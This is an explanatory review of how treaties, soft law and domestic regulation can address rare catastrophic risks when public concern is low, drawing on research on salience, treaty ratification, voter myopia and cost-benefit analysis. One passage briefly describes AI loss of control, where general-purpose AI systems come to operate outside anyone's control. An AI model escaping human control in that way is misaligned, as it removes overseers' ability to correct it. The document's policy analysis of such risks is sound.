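# Treaties and regulation for rare catastrophic risks when public concern is low

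## What has to be achieved, and what low public concern means

A rare catastrophic risk is a hazard that is unlikely in any one year but would do very large, possibly irreversible harm across many countries. Governments can act against such hazards through treaties, looser international commitments, and domestic regulation. All of these require resources now, and when they work, people see nothing happen. Most people seldom think about these hazards. Scholars and officials disagree about whether governments can agree on serious protection without a disaster or a wave of public alarm first.

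No agreed threshold separates a catastrophe of this kind from an ordinary disaster. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, list several candidates: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, the death of a tenth of the world's population, and the death of a quarter. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates, which puts it around the lowest threshold and far below the others. The US Congress's 2022 definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives no numbers and covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization".

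An asteroid more than a kilometre across could alter the global climate and threaten civilisation, and one between 140 metres and a kilometre could kill millions, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025). Astronomers have already found more than 96% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across.

An engineered pandemic would start with the accidental or deliberate release of a germ that people had altered or built. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models gained certain abilities. One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and a follow-up test found that models could already do it. A death toll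 of 100,000 is far below every threshold above, so a catastrophe from this source should be less likely than these figures.

Nuclear war has been studied in a similar way. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the PR Newswire press release *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. Spread evenly over twenty years, these are roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

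The last example is loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts find this implausible, and others think it likely enough to prepare for. The word "rare" fits this hazard least well. Sundaram and Mani report that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at about one in ten this century. Critics are right that such numbers are subjective guesses, but no better estimates exist.

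A hazard with a 0.25% chance of occurring each year has about a 1% chance of occurring during a four-year term of office and about an 18% chance during an eighty-year life. A minister who ignores it will therefore almost certainly not have to face it while in office.

### Concern, salience and mobilisation

Public concern is the share of people who say they are worried about a hazard when asked. Salience is how high they rank it against other issues when they vote, give money or protest. Mobilisation is the actual voting, giving and protesting. People often treat all three as "public opinion", but one can be high while another is low.

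In a made-up poll of 1,000 adults, the pollster first reads out a list and asks about each item, "Does this worry you?" The pollster then asks an open question, "What is the most important problem facing the country?", to which each person may give one answer.

| Issue | Say it worries them | Name it as most important |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 840 | 280 |
| Health care | 790 | 210 |
| Immigration | 580 | 190 |
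| Crime | 700 | 150 |
| Housing | 690 | 120 |
| The rare hazard | 650 | 8 |
| Other, or no answer | – | 42 |

Nearly two thirds of these people worry about the hazard, more than worry about immigration. The hazard still comes last in the open question, because each person can give only one answer and they name something else.

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, formalizes the mechanism. Each person gives every issue a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and each issue has a gap between what the person wants and what they get. The issue with the largest product of weight and gap is that person's "most important problem". For example, if a respondent gives prices a weight of 0.4 and the hazard 0.1, and the gaps on a ten-point scale are 5 and 8, the products are 2.0 for prices and 0.8 for the hazard. If inflation then eases and the gap on prices shrinks to 1, the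 product for prices falls to 0.4 and the hazard becomes the most important problem, even though its own weight and gap have not changed. Wlezien also allows that people may judge by outcomes instead of policy, in which case a catastrophe that has not happened gives them no reason for dissatisfaction.

A low rank in polls that ask for the most important problem is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Changing the question's wording does little to help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that people answer almost identically when asked for the most important "issue" instead. Answers are also very scattered. In the surveys behind *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, even the most common answer, inflation, came from only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents.

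Mobilisation depends less on the average level of concern than on how intensely some people care. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their field, describe "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one topic and vote, donate and protest over it. Their example is American gun control, which has majority support in polls but keeps failing against a smaller, more motivated opposition. In a country of 50 million adults, the eight people per thousand in the made-up poll would be 400,000 citizens. They could have considerable influence if they organised, but if they stayed at home, politicians would have little reason to respond to the 65% who worry.

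Leaders and officials have their own concerns, which polls of the public don't measure. On 29 January 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid named 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at 1.3%. The Global Challenges Foundation recounts that this crossed a technical protocol's 1% threshold for international warnings, so the UN's space office formally notified every member state. (The estimate peaked at 3.1% and had dropped to 0.004% by 24 February.) The American law of 2022 is another example of officials attending to such hazards. It orders the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks and report to Congress every ten years, and Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that it passed with support from both parties.

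"Low public concern" can mean that few people worry about a hazard, or that many worry but hardly anyone ranks it high among their concerns. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's account of why people neglect rare risks applies mostly to the first case, while polls on AI show the second. When people already worry about a hazard but rank other issues higher, a campaign to frighten them addresses the wrong problem.

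### Free riding

Even a government that takes a hazard seriously has a reason to let others deal with it. Suppose an asteroid threatens ten countries, a mission to deflect it costs 10 billion dollars, and success would spare each country 3 billion in expected damage. The mission is worth 30 billion to the group but only 3 billion to whichever country pays, so each does best if another pays. Free riding means benefiting from protection without paying one's share of the cost.

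Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because nobody can exclude those who did not contribute. Boyd and Wilson, whom Sundaram and Mani cite, apply the term to reducing global catastrophic risk in general, and add that future generations stand to gain the most. Those generations cannot contribute or vote. Regulation strengthens the temptation to rely on others' efforts, since a country with loose rules may also attract the firms that stricter countries drive away. Much of a treaty's purpose is to make each state's contribution conditional on the others'.

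### The life of a treaty, and who can stop it

A treaty starts with a mandate, a decision by governments, usually inside an international organisation, that talks should begin and what they should cover. Reluctant states can stop the process most easily at this stage, by withholding the mandate or narrowing it. Lack of interest can have the same effect. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports that talks on bringing autonomous weapons under an existing arms convention had so far produced no rules, and that the great powers had shown little interest in them.

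In the negotiation that follows, many forums work by consensus, so a text goes forward only if no delegation objects. A single state can therefore delay the text or demand weaker wording in exchange for its assent. Adoption then fixes the text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the default rule at a conference called for the purpose is a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Under the default, a blocking group needs more than a third of the votes.

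The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that signing most treaties among many countries only requires a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification. The state does not yet have to carry out the terms. A government can also decline to sign.

A state normally consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it, and most governments need domestic approval first. Depending on the constitution, a parliament, a senate, a head of state or some combination of these can refuse. There is generally no deadline, so a legislature can block ratification without voting against it, and it can easily postpone a subject that no voter asks about. States can also ratify with reservations, which exempt them from particular clauses, unless the treaty forbids it.

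A treaty enters into force once enough parties have consented to it, and it then binds those parties. The treaty sets the number required, and that choice can prevent it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can block it, and it has never entered into force. A 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations needs 35 states and had 34 by October 2026.

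After that, each state has to pass laws, find money and hire inspectors, and legislatures, ministries and affected industries can undermine the treaty at this stage without the state withdrawing from it. A treaty may also start without verification, the means by which parties check on one another. Rhodes and Kemp compare the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The chemical weapons treaty has an inspection regime and an organisation of around 500 staff, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no verification, because talks to add it failed in the early 2000s.

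Voters have almost no direct part in the early steps. They influence the outcome mainly through legislatures, which vote on ratification and on domestic laws and budgets. Low public concern may therefore do little harm to negotiations but make it much harder to get a treaty through the legislature.

### Soft law and regulatory schemes

Soft law consists of declarations, standards and commitments that are not legally binding. States often choose the word "declaration" to signal this, and the United Nations guide gives the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as an example. Soft law needs no ratification, so it avoids most of the blocking points above, but any party can also abandon it without legal consequences. It can become binding over time, as parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have done through custom.

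A regulatory scheme governs companies, laboratories and individuals, whereas a treaty governs states. It consists of licences, standards, inspections or liability rules, and a national authority enforces it. A country can set up a scheme alone or coordinate it with other countries, and a treaty can require its parties to have one. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders is a typical proposal. Specialists in the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* lowered their risk estimate from 1.5% to 0.4% assuming that governments required such screening and AI developers put safeguards on their models.

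### Four senses of "achieved"

When someone asks whether an agreement on a catastrophic risk is achievable, the word can mean any of these:

- A text exists. Negotiators have finished and adopted it.
- The states that matter have joined. For nuclear testing those are the states with nuclear programmes, and a hundred others cannot stand in for them.
- The text has depth, meaning that it makes states do what they would not have done without it. A ban on something nobody wanted to build has none.
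- The risk has fallen.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a treaty exists with whether it works. The biological weapons treaty has been in force since 1975 and nearly every state belongs to it, so one writer can cite it as proof that governments will outlaw a catastrophic weapon, while another can call it a failure because it has no inspections. Rhodes and Kemp judge that international law covers several of the great hazards "but usually inadequately". Work on asteroid risk has progressed without a dedicated treaty. Astronomers have found almost all the largest asteroids, and in 2022 NASA struck a small one with a spacecraft and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

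A fall in risk is also the hardest of the four to observe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, the chance of fifty years without one is 78%. If a treaty halves the yearly chance, that rises to 88%. Fifty quiet years are therefore only weak evidence that the treaty reduced the risk, so anyone judging an agreement has to rely on indirect signs such as weapons destroyed, sites inspected or asteroids found.

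### The four views

Some hold that governments act on rare catastrophic risks only after a disaster. Others hold that experts and officials can reach agreement without public pressure. An economic view is that costs and incentives decide the outcome, whatever the public thinks. Still others would start with soft law, technical standards and national rules rather than a treaty.

They disagree on three questions of fact. Have states made agreements on such hazards without public alarm, and did those agreements have any depth? Do disasters produce good agreements that last, or hurried ones that weaken as people forget the disaster? Can campaigners raise concern before anything has gone wrong, and in a way that changes what governments do?

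## The view that governments act only after a disaster

Jonathan Wiener supplies much of the argument for this view, although he doesn't think neglect of rare risks is inevitable. He contrasts these risks with the tragedy of the commons, in which, for example, each fishing boat gains by catching more, but together the boats ruin the stock. Communities often escape this because catches fall gradually and the losses recur, so people learn to set quotas and punish cheats. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes because they have had no chance to learn from them.

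### No memories to go by

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. For example, R is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall (Yudkowsky 2008). The same shortcut distorts estimates of danger. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which Yudkowsky describes, people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur.

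According to Wiener, people worry about some rare dangers and ignore others depending on whether the danger has left memorable examples. Plane crashes are rare, but everyone can picture one. Nobody can remember an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, so people who judge risk by what they can remember estimate its likelihood as close to zero. Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic". Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) adds that people rely on the feelings attached to their memories, and existential risks have left no such feelings.

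Zeckhauser and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that once a danger frightens people, they pay too little attention to how unlikely it is and exaggerate the benefits of measures against it, a bias the two call probability neglect. *Availability Cascades*, which Sunstein wrote with the economist Timur Kuran, describes how such fears grow through public discussion, as each person's alarm makes the danger seem more familiar and believable to the next. One of its cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on top of an old chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein regard the alarm there as a mass scare about a minor risk.

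If Wiener and Sunstein are both right, attention to a rare risk jumps from too little to too much after a disaster. This is a poor way to govern, but it supports the view that governments don't act until a disaster happens.

Wiener (2010) suggests that the public worries less than experts do about the rarest risks, although experts often complain that the public frets over tiny ones. *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a set of slides for a conference in Paris, includes a sketched graph of concern against probability. Public concern is higher than expert concern for unusual events that people can easily recall, but lower for events so unlikely that nobody has seen one.

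The graph is a sketch without data, but some surveys are consistent with it. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) cites two. Tonn's survey suggests that people don't expect an existential catastrophe within the next 500 years. The survey by Schubert and colleagues suggests that people don't see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some survive. Majorities can still say that a named hazard worries them, so the reversal probably describes what people think about unprompted better than how they answer a direct question.

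### Numbness to large numbers

Even someone who can imagine the catastrophe may not feel its size. Wiener's slides contrast several ways concern might change with the number of deaths. It could rise in proportion, so that every death counts equally, or faster, if people regard one disaster with a million victims as worse than a million separate deaths. It could also rise more and more slowly, or even fall once the numbers become overwhelming, which Wiener calls "mass numbing" after the work of psychologist Paul Slovic.

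Suppose concern rises by one unit each time the death toll becomes ten times larger. If an accident with 100 deaths gets 2 units of concern, a catastrophe with 100 million deaths gets 8. The catastrophe kills a million times as many people but gets four times the concern.

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found in an experiment that people gave more money to help one named hungry child than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. This is good evidence about charity, but governments set budgets differently, and an analyst in a finance ministry can calculate the scale of a harm without an emotional response to it. Numbing probably explains weak public demand better than it explains neglect by officials.

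### Punishment that nobody would be left to impose

The law prevents many harms by threatening to punish whoever causes them. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* explains that this threat is ineffective when the harm could destroy the institutions that would impose the penalty.

If a company's laboratory has a 0.1% chance each year of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage, the expected harm is 10 billion dollars a year. If the company is worth 2 billion dollars, a court can take no more than that, so fear of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend only about 2 million dollars a year on safety. If no court would survive the accident, fear of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend anything. Wiener adds that firms take larger risks when they expect a government to bail them out.

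Elections have the same weakness, because voters can punish a government after a badly handled flood but not after a catastrophe that ends elections.

Public alarm does not fix this problem directly. The remedy is regulation that binds companies beforehand, and politicians have to want to pass it.

### A four-year term

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that politicians with short terms have little to gain from precautions against such hazards. The hazard is unlikely to occur while they are in office, and the precautions will mostly benefit their successors.

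A hazard with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 100 million people would kill an average of 100,000 people a year, more than twice as many as die on American roads. The chance that it strikes during a four-year term is only about 0.4%.

Suppose a programme would halve the yearly chance of the catastrophe and so save 50,000 expected lives a year. According to Wiener's 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, Posner valued a life at just 50,000 dollars to show that precautions are worth their cost even on pessimistic assumptions, while the US government was using about 7 million dollars to assess health rules. The programme is worth 2.5 billion dollars a year at Posner's value and 350 billion at the government's. But over one term it lowers the chance of the catastrophe only from about 0.4% to 0.2%. In roughly 499 terms out of 500, events turn out the same with or without the programme, so voters see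 its cost but no result.

The argument is weaker for people who stay in their jobs longer. An official with a forty-year career has about a 4% chance of being in the job when this hazard strikes, which is still low but ten times the politician's chance.

### What American voters reward

If Posner is right about the incentives, voters should give politicians little credit for preparing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on ordinary natural disasters in the United States, such as floods, storms and earthquakes. For every county outside Alaska, they combined results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each vote. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and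 hurricane planning. Their model removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as party loyalty or frequent flooding, could not produce the result by themselves.

The president's party gained votes where relief had increased. Raising relief from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost about 27,000 dollars. Spending on preparedness brought the party no detectable gain. Relief won votes only when it reached individuals as direct payments, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

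Preparedness nonetheless saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. With damage averaging $47 billion per cycle, that is about $49 million saved for $6.7 million spent, or $7.37 per dollar. Including savings in later years, after allowing for interest and wear on the flood defences, they put total savings at about $15 per dollar spent. The federal government meanwhile spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

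The 15 dollars is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. Those were probably the most urgent, so an additional dollar would have returned less. But even a return of 5 dollars would make the neglect expensive.

Forgetfulness does not explain the result well, because Healy and Malhotra found that spending just before an election won about as many votes as earlier spending. Confusion about which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main cause either, since voters failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

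Other studies have confirmed that relief wins votes, but few of them measured preparedness. The main challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents mostly kept this preference after reading arguments for relief, and they favoured hypothetical candidates who had spent on prevention. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures.

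Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters reward relief because they hear about it. Disasters and the help that follows make the news, but few people hear about a new flood wall. Politicians may also misread the public. A 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

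These results are compatible with the county data, because a survey that tells people about a governor's spending on prevention gives them information that most real voters lack. A president deciding on a budget has no more electoral reason to fund prevention that voters would like but never notice than prevention they don't want. The remedy for voters not noticing is different, though, because a government can publicise its preparations without waiting for a disaster.

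In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency tried something close to this with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked with local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways.

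Americans have seen many floods and storms, and some have seen a flood wall hold. But even a well-informed voter cannot have seen protection work against a hazard that has never occurred. The incentives are therefore probably worse for rare catastrophic risks than for the disasters in these studies, although neither study tested that.

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several thought that serious change would require a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, one senior adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after the attacks of September 11, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything beyond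 the next task.

The sample was small, and Nathan and Hyams recruited it partly through their own contacts. One interviewee also described a counterexample, in which they persuaded a senior congressional staff member to change a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on one of these hazards, though according to the interviewee, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

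### When the neglect ends

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts know about the problem and the public ignores it. A dramatic event then makes people alarmed but confident that society can solve the problem quickly. They lose interest as they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Any agencies and laws created during the period of alarm may remain.

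Concern about flood protection fell in New Orleans in the years after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller than those figures imply. Healy and Malhotra, who report both polls, also describe the delays that followed Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the city's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978, but it moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still incomplete when Katrina arrived.

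Alarm can also pass without producing any law. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained this by arguing that the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists develop, and the political mood mostly change independently of one another. Policy change becomes likely when someone brings all three together during a short period called a policy window.

Hurricane Katrina helped California fund flood control because experts there had already identified what needed repair. In January 2005 the state's water department published a warning about its flood defences, and experts called the situation in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Katrina struck Louisiana that August. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour, after supporters had cited Katrina on the ballot. Most voters in Los Angeles County supported the measure, although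 they would gain little from the work directly.

Kingdon's policy windows can also open after an election or a change of government, so his theory doesn't support the claim that governments act only after a disaster.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied which disasters change policy. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes or could cause harm, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Its effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings in response to earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

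The county data support Birkland's caution. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more disaster damage received more relief but no significant increase in preparedness. Most disasters did not end the neglect, though Katrina may have done so briefly because it was exceptionally visible.

A more defensible version of this view is that a disaster is usually necessary for government action but rarely sufficient. Someone must also have a proposal ready and get it adopted before people lose interest. States can sometimes do this internationally, as when they adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. But a contested treaty can easily take longer to negotiate than it took people in New Orleans to lose interest in the city's levees, and it must then be ratified.

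### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

If governments learn only from disasters, the worst hazards pose the greatest problem, because a government cannot learn in time from a disaster that destroys it. Posner's *Catastrophe* focuses on events that could end human life, including a large asteroid impact and an attack with an engineered germ. He did not count even the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, as a true catastrophe. Wiener's review notes that prices usually rise as a resource runs short, which gives warning, whereas these events may come without any.

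A defender of the view can reply that governments will learn from smaller disasters, as California did from Katrina. An accidental release that killed 10,000 people might well lead to stricter rules for laboratories. But this depends on the smaller disaster coming first. If the survivable version of a hazard is ten times as common as the unsurvivable one, and the two occur independently, there is still a one in eleven chance that the unsurvivable one comes first. Some hazards may have no smaller version. For example, Posner considered the possibility that a particle accelerator could create a kind of matter that converts the whole Earth into a small lump.

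Wiener's answer is anticipatory precaution, which means acting on foresight before anyone has experience of the danger. He thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, which is the reason people often give. The effects of a new food additive may be very uncertain, but a government can allow it, watch what happens and withdraw it if people fall ill. It can't use trial and error when the first error might leave no chance to correct it.

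This does not justify every precaution. Wiener warns in his review that trying to deflect an asteroid could make the collision worse or break the asteroid into several pieces more likely to hit the Earth. A tax on greenhouse gases might encourage another energy source with a small catastrophic risk of its own. Someone who worries about unlikely disasters also has to count those that the remedy might cause. That may sometimes mean choosing a different remedy, preferably one that reduces several risks at once.

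Officials also have trouble deciding which catastrophic risks to address first, because the list grows as they consider less likely ones. Assigning an infinite value to human survival doesn't help, since any extinction scenario with a chance above zero then has an infinite expected loss, so officials can't rank these scenarios.

Wiener would give this work to oversight offices at the centre of government, such as the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews the rules that other agencies propose. Such an office can send back a rule that would do more harm than good, and it can prompt an agency to deal with a neglected hazard.

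Such an office would have to take up hazards that voters haven't raised, while answering to a president with a four-year term. If it could do that, the view that governments act on rare catastrophic risks only after a disaster would be wrong.

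## The view that experts and officials can agree without public pressure

Governments settle most of their business with little public attention. Officials from different countries agree on radio frequencies, runway markings and labels for dangerous cargo without first having to alarm voters. Supporters of this view think governments can handle rare catastrophic risks in the same way. Low public concern may even help, because ministers can make concessions that would look weak if the public were paying attention.

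For countries to reach a deal without public pressure, specialists have to agree about the danger and get access to decision-makers. The deal the specialists recommend then has to get through each country's domestic politics.

### How specialists bring governments together

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" in 1992 for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Its members share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, some basic values and a policy they want governments to adopt.

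Suppose twelve governments have to decide whether to license experiments that make flu viruses more contagious. Officials don't know how likely a leak is, so each government asks its own virologists. These virologists read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so all twelve governments get much the same advice. Some of the virologists then take jobs in health ministries or join negotiating delegations. By the time formal talks begin, the governments already agree on what the problem is and mostly have to bargain over details.

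Haas's best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean. In the 1970s marine scientists and ecologists, working with the UN's environment programme, persuaded governments to control waste from rivers and factories as well as oil from ships. Algeria's leaders at first treated pollution control as a concern of rich countries but came to support it after specialists gained influence in the government. The pollution was already visible, though, so the case is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has seen.

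Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, studied a case closer to catastrophic risk. In the late 1950s and 1960s, a group of American strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, since each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Some joined the government, and some discussed the idea with Soviet scientists. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. There was some public pressure, however, as Americans living near proposed missile sites had protested against them in 1969.

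Both cases leave some doubt about who influenced whom, because a government that already wants an agreement may appoint specialists who favour one. The mechanism also depends on specialists agreeing. They largely agree about asteroids but disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, so a government can find a respected adviser to support almost any AI policy it prefers.

### What can pass at home

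In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments at one level and with their own legislatures, parties and interest groups at the other. A country's "win-set" is the range of deals that would win approval at home. An agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over how many surprise inspections a year each may carry out in the other's high-security laboratories. A's legislature will approve 8 or more, because it thinks fewer would miss too much. B's legislature has 100 members, and a treaty needs 60 votes. Thirty members distrust foreign inspectors and will reject anything above 6. The other 70 have heard nothing from voters, so they follow the health ministry, which accepts up to 14. B's win-set, the range its legislature would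 approve, therefore runs from 0 to 14, and the negotiators can settle on any number from 8 to 14.

If a television series about foreign spies then makes the treaty famous, 25 of those 70 members may fear losing their seats and join the objectors. That would leave only 45 votes for more than 6 inspections. B's win-set would shrink to 0 to 6 inspections and no longer overlap with A's.

Putnam observed that publicity often draws in groups with little to lose if talks fail, and that this is one reason diplomats prefer secrecy. But public attention can also widen the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. For example, a television series about a laboratory leak might lead voters to press objectors to accept more inspections. Low public attention helps only when most of the people it keeps out would oppose the agreement, and it doesn't help get a treaty onto a crowded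 legislative calendar.

An organised industry can narrow the win-set without any publicity. Suppose 8 inspections a year would cost each of B's twenty biotechnology companies $10 million in lost production, or $200 million in total. The treaty would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, which is $10 for each of B's 50 million people. Hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $10, but a company could sensibly spend $1 million on lobbyists to save $10 million. If the companies win over 11 of the 70 friendly members, a deal for 8 inspections gets 59 votes and fails, even though its expected benefit is more than twice its cost.

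### Quiet politics

The main objection to this view is that businesses can shape regulation to suit themselves when the public isn't paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this objection in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters follow this subject, and the managers usually got the rules they wanted. They knew more about it than politicians did, lobbied, and sat on the committees that drafted the rules. Managers had less control over rules on executive pay, which voters did care about.

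The objection matters more for some hazards than others. No industry loses money when astronomers look for asteroids, but stricter rules for laboratories or AI developers would cost companies money. Those companies employ many of the specialists whom a government would consult, so an epistemic community might give governments the industry's view.

Business does not always get its way when the public is paying little attention, however. A company that checks every order for synthetic DNA has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, so it may welcome a rule requiring both to check. Officials can then work with the companies that support the rule against those that oppose it, and each side has a reason to point out errors in the other's figures.

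Companies that sell in many countries may also prefer one strict rule to a different rule in each. In the 1980s American banks wanted their Japanese competitors to face the same capital requirements, which helped produce the Basel bank rules. Some chemical companies came to support the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer once they expected to sell substitutes. But a company will usually lobby for standards it already meets, so rules made this way may require little change in what companies do.

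Governments can also hire enough specialists to check what companies tell them. And an industry may accept a moderate rule now because it fears a harsher one after an accident. In that case public concern still influences the outcome, even though nobody is alarmed yet.

### The cost-benefit route

Officials can also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which many governments already apply to roads and air pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it would justify far more spending on catastrophe prevention. Their argument doesn't rely on public alarm or on the interests of distant generations.

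They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1.85% per decade. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

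Ord's figure for AI combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The 50% now looks much too low, and the 20% is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new germs, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They estimate the total cost at about $320 billion over a decade, but use $400 billion to be cautious. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

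The "value of a statistical life" measures how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies infer this value mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

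Lowering the risk by 0.1 points would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Analysts also discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. With a discount rate of 7% a year and all the benefits arriving at the end of the decade, the total falls to $646 billion. About 80% of it would go to Americans who are already alive. The result is much larger under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

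| | Cautious assumptions | More reasonable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to the United States | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

Most of the doubt is about how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is plausible but has not been measured. On the cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

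A package can also pass the test even if some of its parts would fail it. The wastewater network accounts for about $122 billion of the cost, and a government should fund it only if it is worth that much by itself. If several programmes each take a noticeable share of national income, paying for one makes the next harder to afford, so a country may do best to fund only some of them, even when each would pass alone.

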